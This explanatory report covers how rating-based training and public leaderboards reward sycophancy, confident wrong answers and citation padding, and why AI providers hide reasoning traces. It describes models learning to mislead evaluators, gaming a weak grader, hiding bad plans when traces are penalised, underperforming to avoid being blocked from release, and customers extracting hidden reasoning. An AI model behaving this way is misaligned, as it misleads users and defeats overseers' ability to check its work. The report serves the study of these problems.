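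People's overall opinion of the system, which covered trust, usefulness and their intention to use it again, was about the same whether it never refused, refused twice or refused four times. The exception was people who strongly disliked uncertainty, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher. They were also worse than others at telling true answers from false ones.

A company that collects a rating for every answer would therefore see much lower ratings for refusals, while one that asks about the product as a whole might see no drop. Nahar and colleagues warn that training on ratings of single answers could teach models to guess, as scoring rules that penalise "I don't know" may already do.

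### Agreement with the user

When a model disagrees with the user rather than admitting doubt, she gets a definite answer, but not the one she hoped for. The opposite of such disagreement is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or candour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is and how people respond to it.

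Researchers gave 11 leading models 3,027 requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. That figure is probably a gap in percentage points, because the researchers present each model's result as a difference from the human rate of 39%. The endorsement rate leaves out replies that didn't clearly approve or disapprove, which left 885 of the 3,027 for the median model.

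The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the community had decided the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a single reply. One of these also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI over eight turns. In all three, the sycophantic version endorsed what the user had done, and the comparison version disapproved.

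| Effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a scale from 1 to 7 | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
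| Feeling of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the agreeable version higher in every respect, including its integrity. The agreeable version also changed what they thought of themselves, and in all three experiments this effect was larger than any effect on their opinion of the adviser. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of those given the disapproving version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given the agreeable one.

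Participants often called the sycophantic model "objective", "fair" or "honest". They may have wanted a candid opinion and believed they were getting one. If so, the ratings show less about how much people value candour than about how hard it is for them to recognise it when the candid answer would be unwelcome.

The comparison version also makes the result harder to interpret, because a model that always disapproves isn't the same as a candid one. In the imagined conflicts, its disapproval matched the community's verdict. But nobody had judged the real conflicts discussed in the live chat, and some participants had presumably behaved well. A person who is wrongly told that she was at fault has good reason to rate the reply poorly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version. One would be hard to construct, because they found that readers often took neutral replies as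 approval.

Each participant also saw only one version, so "preferred" means that one group gave higher ratings than another. No participant chose between a flattering version and a critical one.

### When more flattery doesn't help

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a more flattering one. About 1,500 Americans each completed ten of 30 decision tasks from economics. In one task, participants have $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The amount they send doubles, but there is a 10% chance that it disappears. In another, participants estimate a tax bill and earn a bonus for coming within $500.

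Participants first reported which way they were leaning. They then decided alone or after chatting for up to four minutes with one of the two chatbots. The chatbots had the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one was also told to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Each participant used both chatbots without knowing how they differed.

Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot. The ordinary chatbot brought the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations compared with deciding alone. The more sycophantic one had no clear effect on this gap. Of 249 researchers who had predicted the result for a sycophantic chatbot, 82% expected it to push people further apart.

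After each chat, participants rated its usefulness and how much they enjoyed it. They also chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one in a later task, and the researchers honored that choice for a random 1% of participants. Half of the chats used GPT-4o and half the newer GPT-5.2, so readers can compare the effect of flattery with the effect of a better model.

| | Average | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of the newer model |
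|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, from 1 to 5 | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, from 1 to 5 | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Chose the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

The effects of sycophancy are tiny, and the evidence that it affects whether people choose the chatbot again is weak (p < 0.10). These results are still informative because about 10,000 chats were enough to detect even a modest preference for extra flattery. The more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary one did, but they didn't rate it higher, and it seems to have helped them less on questions with a right answer.

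### Reconciling the two results

The experiments cover different parts of the scale from criticism to flattery. Cheng and colleagues report that their sycophantic model in the live chat endorsed users about as often as leading products do. Conlon and Schwardmann designed their ordinary chatbot to resemble such products. The sycophantic model that won in the first experiment may therefore have been close to the ordinary chatbot used as the comparison in the second.

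| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| More flattering version | Endorses what the user did | Strongly supports the user's leaning |
| Comparison version | Disapproves of what the user did | Ordinary chatbot, mildly flattering |
| Subject | Personal conflicts | Economic decisions, 24 of 30 with money at stake |
| Versions each person met | One | Both |
| Ratings of the more flattering version | Clearly higher | Very slightly lower |

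On this reading, people's ratings rise as a model moves from disapproval to ordinary validation and then level off. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly suggest that existing models may already be near users' "bliss point". The effect sizes also fit this reading. In the live chat about real conflicts, approval raised quality ratings by almost 8% of the scale's range. In the economic tasks, extra sycophancy lowered usefulness ratings by less than 2% of the range.

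But the two measures of sycophancy differ. Cheng and colleagues counted endorsements of what a person had already done, while Conlon and Schwardmann counted arguments for and against something a person was about to do. A model could be typical of the market on one measure and extreme on the other.

The difference in subject could also explain much of the conflict without any bliss point. Someone estimating a tax bill earns money for the right figure, and she can lose that money if the AI agrees with her wrong guess. Someone describing a quarrel with her sister has no money at stake, but the reply bears on whether she is a decent person. Conlon and Schwardmann expect flattery to have more influence where a person's identity or ego is at stake. Their participants were also more eager to consult the AI on tasks with a correct answer than on other tasks, and less eager to consult it on moral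 ones.

Comparing the versions may also have affected the results. Someone who uses two advisers over ten tasks may notice that one raises objections she hadn't thought of, whereas with only an agreeable adviser she couldn't tell what it had left out. To separate these explanations, researchers could have the same people try a disapproving, an ordinary and a strongly flattering model on both kinds of task.

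The experiment on conflicts shows that people give a model lower ratings when it condemns their conduct, but not how they would rate one that was sympathetic and still pointed out the sister's side of the quarrel. The economic experiment shows that providers may gain nothing by making an ordinary model more one-sided. None of its chatbots was less flattering than the ordinary one, so it doesn't show whether people want a less flattering model than they have now.

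### What models on the market do

Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether companies' models are becoming more flattering. They sent 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each of the 30 tasks, to 54 other models from eight companies. All 54 gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. However, 35 were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less one-sided than the more sycophantic one. They found no significant rise in one-sidedness among models released since 2024.

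This suggests that companies could sell more flattering models but choose not to. That fits the slightly lower ratings for the more sycophantic chatbot and OpenAI's decision in 2025 to withdraw an overly sycophantic ChatGPT update. But the survey covers only first replies to messages about economic decisions, so a model that seems restrained about a savings plan may still take the user's side in a family quarrel. About a quarter of the replies also contained no argument on either side, and the researchers scored these as evenly balanced.

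## How rewarding a good impression changes answers and reasoning

Developers train later versions of a model on people's ratings of its answers. Many participants in the experiments above overlooked mistakes or gave lower marks to hesitation and disagreement. If the raters used in training do the same, the model can learn to sound confident and agree with users even when its answers are wrong.

### From a rater's choice to a new model

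Preference training trains a model to give responses that people, or models of people's judgements, rate higher. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A model that can already answer questions writes two responses to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. The developer repeats this for thousands of requests.

People are too slow and expensive to rate every response during training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It reads a request and a response and returns a score, *r*. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores of two responses, A and B, into the probability that a rater will prefer A:

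P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model learns about correctness only through those choices, so a mistake that raters don't notice doesn't lower a response's score.

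In the last step, the first model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A common variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and makes the preferred response in each pair more likely than the other.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things that can be conflated in this process: whether a response is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Of the three, training directly raises only the score.

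### A polished wrong answer and a hesitant right one

Suppose the tenant's lease requires 90 days' notice, and a rater compares two responses. One gives 60 days with a tidy explanation. The other reads, "I think it's 90 days, but the clause is badly worded, so please check it." Suppose raters notice the wrong number 30% of the time and then always choose the hesitant response. Otherwise they judge by style and choose the polished response in 80% of those cases. The polished wrong answer then wins 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the comparisons.

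The Bradley-Terry formula gives the wrong answer a score ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24 points, higher than the hesitant right answer's, so training will favour the wrong answer. Raters would have to notice more than 37.5% of such errors to reverse this, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

Under the same assumptions, the model gains more from polish than from accuracy. If both responses are right and only one is polished, the polished one wins 80% of the time, a lead of about 1.39 points. If both are polished and only one is right, raters notice the error 30% of the time and otherwise choose at random, so the right one wins 65% of the time, a lead of about 0.62 points. A reward model trained on all three comparisons couldn't match every lead exactly, but it would rank the polished wrong answer above the hesitant right one.

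Real raters have some help that this example leaves out. When they see the answers 60 and 90 side by side, they know that at least one is wrong. Developers also use other rewards, such as automatic checks of answers to maths problems.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary preference training makes a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. In one task, a small model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. In the other task, a model wrote short programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

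The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer about the stories, and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators could consult the story or run the program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, reward from public votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
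| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. After training, the story model backed its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. The wrong programs became harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the models' output after training as before.

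These results became a standard illustration of the danger, but a later review cast serious doubt on them. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories down to their opening. By their estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the story model usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward models weren't given the story, so they couldn't have recognised the right answer either.

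Chandna and colleagues repeated the version that used public votes, but with full stories, a newer model and written reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy hardly improved, so most of the gain came from using full stories. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

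The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. They do fit a narrower claim, that a model learns to persuade when it can't find the truth and its judge can't check the answer. Developers can avoid the first problem by giving the model the whole document, but it is harder to ensure that raters can check the answers when the questions are too hard for them.

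### Measuring whether a justification helps

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to measure whether the text beside an answer helps a reader judge it. They call this text the justification, which may be an explanation or any reasoning the user can see.

A simple success rate would be misleading, because a reader who accepts everything from an accurate model scores well without reading a word. Zhu and colleagues therefore sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly without the justification. Within each group, they calculate how often raters judge the answer correctly once they see the justification. Balanced verifiability is the average of the four scores:

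v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

The first two scores cover wrong answers that the rater had accepted (FP, for false positive) or rejected (TN, for true negative) without the justification. The other two cover right answers that the rater had rejected (FN) or accepted (TP). The reader who accepts everything scores 0 in the first two groups and 1 in the others, for an average of 0.5, the same as guessing.

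The researchers first tried the idea on 19 undergraduates who had passed a screening test. Each judged eight answers to competition-style maths problems without a justification and eight with one. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. That gap is about four judgments out of roughly 145 in each condition, so it could easily be chance. The students were also good at spotting wrong answers unaided, so the justifications had little room to help. Palod and colleagues' readers, who usually couldn't solve the problems they were given, did somewhat better with reasoning than without it.

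Three small AI models replaced human raters for the rest of the study. Their agreement with the students was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is closer to moderate agreement, though Zhu and colleagues call it high, so the results below are only a rough guide to how people would respond.

### What preference optimisation did to errors

The researchers followed two small open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through the stages of their training. On grade-school maths, they compared Tulu after it had learned from example answers with the same model after DPO.

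| Tulu3.1-8B, grade-school maths | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| Wrong answers that raters had accepted without the justification | 0.717 | 0.602 |
| Wrong answers that raters had rejected without it | 0.872 | 0.824 |
| Right answers that raters had rejected without it | 0.872 | 0.889 |
| Right answers that raters had accepted without it | 0.955 | 0.977 |
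| Balanced verifiability | 0.854 | 0.823 |

The model solved many more problems, but raters caught fewer of its remaining mistakes. The largest fall, from 0.717 to 0.602, was for wrong answers that had already looked right without the justification. A final stage of training raised that score to 0.656.

Zhu and colleagues report eight such comparisons, covering both models on four sets of questions. In all eight, raters who saw the justification were less likely after DPO to keep rejecting wrong answers they had rejected without it, and more likely to accept right answers they had first rejected. The justifications seem to have become more persuasive whether or not the answer was right. Balanced verifiability still rose in six of the eight comparisons, because the gains on right answers were often larger than the losses on wrong ones, and fell only on grade-school maths.

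The researchers suggest that preference optimisation makes wrong answers more fluent and so removes clues to the error. The remaining errors may also have become harder to catch because a model that improves from 66% to 82% has stopped making many of its easy mistakes, and those left probably come from harder problems. Separating the two explanations would require comparing justifications for the same wrong answers before and after DPO.

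### Stronger models and less obvious mistakes

The same difficulty affects Zhu and colleagues' comparison of seven models, in which more accurate models often had lower verifiability.

| Model | Grade-school maths: solved | Grade-school maths: v_bal | Competition maths: solved | Competition maths: v_bal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 32.9% | 0.765 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 46.5% | 0.764 |
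| Tulu3.1-8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 48.8% | 0.782 |
| Grok-4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 78.7% | 0.765 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 98.5% | 0.567 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 90.3% | 0.833 |
| Qwen3 | 97.8% | 0.653 | 98.0% | 0.516 |

Zhu and colleagues write that the trend holds on all five sets of questions, but there are clear exceptions. On competition maths, Llama4-Maverick was the third most accurate model and had the highest verifiability of all seven. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3 had the highest verifiability and was more accurate than the three other small models. The paper groups Qwen3 with the frontier models, although the version tested has only 8 billion parameters.

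The lowest scores also depend on very few errors. DeepSeek-V3 got 98.5% of the competition problems right, so half of its verifiability score comes from the other 1.5%. Some of those problems may be unusually confusing, or the answer key may be wrong.

A model with a low score can still be the better choice. If a reader accepted every answer DeepSeek-V3 gave to the grade-school problems, 4.1% of them would be wrong. OLMo2-7B was wrong on 24.6% of the same problems. Raters who saw its justifications caught at most 72.3% of the errors in either group, so at least 6.8% of all its answers would be wrong and still accepted. The reader is better off with DeepSeek-V3, even though she is less likely to notice its errors.

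### Two repairs that added information

Zhu and colleagues tested three changes of style that a developer might try on justifications that hide errors: numbered steps, more formal wording and shorter text. All three lowered verifiability on grade-school maths for every model, by up to 0.080, and had mixed effects elsewhere.

They also used three measures of the model's confidence to identify its least confident responses, then rewrote those to sound unsure. Rewriting either every response or none usually worked best. The improvement was typically below 0.02, because the models' confidence didn't reliably show which answers were wrong.

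In reflect-and-rephrase, one method that worked, the system collects several other answers to the same maths problem, and a model lists where they differ from the original. It then rewrites the justification to make the doubtful steps visible, without changing the final answer. This raised balanced verifiability by 0.024 to 0.083 across three models and two sets of maths problems, mostly because raters caught more wrong answers. For two of the three models on competition maths, raters also became slightly worse at accepting right answers.

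Reflect-and-rephrase didn't work reliably on factual questions, and on one set it lowered Tulu's score by 0.069. For these questions, the researchers instead used oracle-rephrase. A model splits the justification into claims, a stronger model checks each one, and the first model adds a visible note wherever a claim is wrong or can't be verified. This raised scores by 0.026 to 0.086.

A company with access to the stronger model could let it answer the question directly, so oracle-rephrase is more useful as a demonstration than as a product. It shows that readers needed new factual information, which neat wording and well-placed hedges couldn't supply.

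### When the thumbs-up went into training

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

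OpenAI believes that the thumbs-up signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's assessment was early and covered several changes made at once, so it can't establish how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. Automatic evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users and released the update.

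The rollout finished on 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the earlier version on the 28th. It said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests and would block a release over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised to change the training itself and add more safeguards for honesty.

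User ratings had helped train the model and were then used to test it, so the test was unlikely to expose a fault that the ratings had helped create. In Conlon and Schwardmann's economic experiment, however, extra flattery did not raise ratings, so thumbs-up data may reward flattery only in some kinds of conversation.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

GPT-4o had a reputation for sycophancy. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company brought it back for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. OpenAI (2026) explained in January that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The company used their feedback to shape the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

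OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Small (2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it and that several wrongful death lawsuits against the company mention the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions.

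The 0.1% understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, since most ChatGPT users don't pay. It still suggests that the protesters were a small minority. Their attachment is weak evidence of a taste for flattery, because warmth, habit and usefulness for creative writing could all explain it, and a warm model can still correct a user's mistakes. The episode does show that a company can face louder complaints for removing an agreeable model than for keeping it.

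### What public votes reward

Companies also compete on public leaderboards. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user enters a request, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for one. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a ranking, giving each model a single score for all its responses.

In 2024 GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high. To find out why, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for style to the formula:

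P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γz))

Here *s* is a model's score, *z* measures how much the two responses differ in a feature such as length, and γ is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. For length, *z* is based on the difference divided by the total, so a 20-token gap counts for far more between responses of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60 = 0.33) than between responses of 500 and 520 (20/1020 = 0.02). Separating out the effects of length and formatting on votes should make *s* a better measure of content.

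Length mattered much more than headings, lists and bold text. Correcting for style moved GPT-4o mini below most of the leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added tone and emojis to the analysis. The weight for length was 0.238, about eight times the next largest weight for formatting. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Correcting for tone as well as style lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7's.

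These corrections can go too far. If a longer answer wins because it explains more, a formula that attributes the win to length will penalise a real strength. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials to separate the effect of length from the effect of fuller explanation.

### Counting citations

Voters can also reward citations that don't support the claims beside them. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win. The researchers then had a model check, in a sample of about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 in voters' choices and irrelevant ones 0.273, which suggests that few voters opened the links and compared them with the text.

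*OmniScientist* (2025) reports an even stronger pattern in votes on literature reviews, where the number of citations almost determined the winner. Reviews that discussed fewer, better-chosen works often lost to reviews that cited more.

Experts seem harder to impress. On *SciArena*, a similar site where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, they clearly preferred citations that support the text, and their preference for long answers was weaker than on the general sites (*SciArena*, 2025). Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 of these comparisons. They separated the total number of citations from their diversity, which is high when an answer draws evenly on many sources and low when it keeps citing the same few. An answer one standard deviation ahead in diversity was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win,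 but one ahead in the total number was 3.5 points less likely to win.

That distinction may explain part of the disagreement with Search Arena. An answer with more citations usually also has more sources, and voters may like the variety of sources but not the clutter of citations. The voters' expertise could explain the rest.

Hou and colleagues also had four AI judges choose between the same answers, because developers often use such judges in place of people. All four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did, although none could open the sources. The same lead in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the AI judges and by 1.8 points with the researchers. A model trained on the AI judges' choices could therefore be rewarded for citing varied references even if they didn't support its claims.

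### Leaderboards in 2026

Arena now reports more than 10 million monthly users, 82 million votes and, in *Arena reaches $100M in eight months*, annualized revenue of $100 million. It still maintains a style-corrected text ranking. In *Text style control is out of sync*, a user pointed out that the published data lacked a model from the site's top ten, and the data's maintainer added it. Other leaderboards make similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes one that adjusts for response length, formatting and loading time.

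In July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site began to rank models with reward models based on millions of its users' votes. This makes ranking faster, but a reward model can reproduce voters' bias toward long answers or irrelevant citations. By contrast, an index Arena added in October measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion by AI agents in real use. An agent that failed to open a file but reported the task as finished would presumably score badly on deceptive completion, even if its report was pleasant to read.

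### Rewarding the trace

The rewards described so far apply to text that users see. A developer could also reward or penalise the reasoning trace, for example by giving a lower score to any trace in which the model plans to cheat. In 2025, researchers found in experiments that penalising bad-looking thoughts can teach a model to stop writing them down while it continues to misbehave.

The tenant's raw trace contained the line "I can't see the lease". Penalizing that line might make the model admit the problem to her, but it might only remove the line from the trace. Her answer would then be as misleading as before, and the developer would lose the evidence. Training could have the same effect unintentionally if users saw the trace when rating responses, because people tend to find raw traces frustrating.

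OpenAI's policy is to avoid penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, so that reasoning traces stay useful for monitoring. In May 2026 the company disclosed that it had accidentally broken this rule. Traders Union's *OpenAI discloses accidental chain of thought grading affecting released AI models* reports that a limited amount of chain-of-thought grading had affected some released models, and that OpenAI published its analysis. A clean trace from those models is weaker evidence of good behaviour, because training may have rewarded the model for producing it. The accident also shows that a developer can't rely on a policy alone and has to check what its graders receive.

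### Paying for an honest report

OpenAI has also tried rewarding a model's honesty separately from its answer. The model first answers as usual, then receives an instruction to write a "confession" that lists what the answer should have done, whether it did so, and any doubts or judgement calls. A second grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

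*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why rewarding honest confessions might work even if both graders are easy to fool. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The model earns more reward on average by using the trick. When it is then asked to confess, it could deny the trick and fool the second grader half the time, or it could show exactly how the trick worked. A grader can confirm such an admission much more easily than it can judge the whole program. If it does so more than half the time, the model earns more reward by admitting the trick than by denying it.

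The researchers tested this with a letter-writing task in which sentences had to alternate between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their real length, and the grader became worse at catching failures as training went on. The same grader judged the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

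In further tests, training made the model more likely to state that its bad behaviour had caused it to miss an objective. Training had little effect when there was nothing to confess. It had the opposite effect in one test, where the model was told that a high score would prevent its release. After training, the model more often admitted giving wrong answers without stating that it had done so to avoid being blocked from release.

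Confessions work less well when the model is confused. A model that knew the PDF reader had failed could admit that it guessed the notice period, but one that had read the lease and misunderstood the clause would probably report in good faith that its answer was sound. The method also depends on asking the right questions, whereas a trace may contain something nobody thought to ask about. In tests for the influence of hints and biases, a monitor given the confession often did worse than one given the trace. But confessions can work for models that write no trace, which becomes more useful as traces reveal less.

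### Training for answers that others can check

A prover-verifier game rewards reasoning that a weaker reader can check. The developer trains a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and rewards a stronger model, the prover, for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. The developer also trains a prover to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and uses these persuasive mistakes to train the verifier. In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used this method on grade-school maths, and the clearer reasoning also helped people who had little time to check it.

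The prover writes clearer solutions but solves fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. Researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax, and in 2026 Kim and Lee tried to reduce it by proposing a version of the game that separates the goals of accuracy and clarity. The loss is worthwhile only if somebody checks the work, because a user who accepts every answer without reading it would receive more wrong ones.

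Zhu and colleagues' rewriting methods avoid that drawback because they don't change the final answer. But they add work, since reflect-and-rephrase has to generate several extra answers, compare them and rewrite the justification each time a user asks a question.

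## Why providers summarise or hide reasoning and how developers respond

Since 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have made different choices about who may read the reasoning their models are trained to write out, but all three now keep the raw traces of their leading models private.

### From o1 to an empty field

OpenAI set the pattern with o1, its first reasoning model. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), explains that users will see a model-written summary instead of the raw trace. It admits that this has disadvantages and says OpenAI tried to partly make up for them by teaching o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, reports that OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to trick o1 into revealing the rest of the trace.

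The Chinese company DeepSeek took the opposite course in January 2025 by showing users the whole trace from its R1 model. Developers could also get the trace through the company's API, which lets software send requests to the model, according to Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, a translation of the press release. DeepSeek (2025) also allowed anyone to train other models on R1's output.

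Less than three weeks later, OpenAI began showing longer summaries for its o3-mini model. The company told Jackson that the raw trace would stay hidden because it was hard to understand. A processing step would simplify it, remove unsafe content and translate it into the user's language. TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* quotes one user who asked for the full chain of thought and another who was disappointed to get "still a summary".

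Like DeepSeek, Anthropic at first showed users its model's raw thinking. *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) describes the visible thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, as a research preview. When it released Claude 4 three months later, Anthropic began using a smaller model to condense the longest traces. It said that only about 5% of traces needed this and that customers who wanted the raw text could ask its sales team for access. Google also replaced the raw thoughts of Gemini 2.5 with summaries in May 2025.

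| Date | Provider | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1 shows a summary only |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 shows its raw trace |
| February 2025 | OpenAI | o3-mini shows a longer summary |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows its raw trace |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 4 shows most traces in full and summarises the longest |
| May 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 shows summaries in place of raw thoughts |
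| February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Code, its programming tool, stops showing thinking by default |

Anthropic has since gone further by having its API leave the thinking field empty on newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, unless the developer asks for a summary. Anthropic says no setting returns the raw trace, although customers pay for every token of it. OpenAI also offers summaries, according to its developer guide, as does Google's Gemini API. A commenter in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output*, a forum thread from June 2026, observed that almost every big AI company now hides its models' actual reasoning. The main exceptions are models that people can download, such as R1, since whoever runs the model can read all of its output.

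All these settings are for developers. The tenant with the lease sees a summary only if the company that built her advice service requests one and shows it to her.

### Rivals who learn from the trace

Distillation means training one model on the output of another. Reasoning traces are valuable for this because they contain the working as well as the answer, and a model usually learns more from both than from the answer alone. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models and reported that the two largest, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1-mini.

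OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding o1's trace. Jackson quotes an early 2025 Reddit comment by Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, that showing the whole trace "leads to competitive distillation", although the company knew that at least its power users wanted it.

Anthropic has had to protect its reasoning traces more than once. Its API sends developers Claude's full reasoning in encrypted form, and they return it with the next message so that Claude can continue where it left off. *Preserved thinking* explains that encryption wasn't enough, because a customer could get Claude to print its reasoning by altering the earlier part of a conversation. The API now checks that nothing before the encrypted reasoning has changed. This check applies to all accounts on the two newest models, but only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on some others.

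Honest developers also alter earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation. They can choose either to get an error or to have the affected reasoning removed so that Claude continues without it. Anthropic has built other ways to shorten conversations and change tools, but developers have to adapt their software to use them.

As another safeguard, Claude may refuse to include its internal reasoning in an answer on several recent models, and the API labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction". A developer whose prompt tells Claude to think out loud could therefore get a refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* advises these developers to change the prompt instead of trying another model, and Anthropic directs them to the thinking field. That field is empty by default on these models, so developers must first turn on reasoning summaries.

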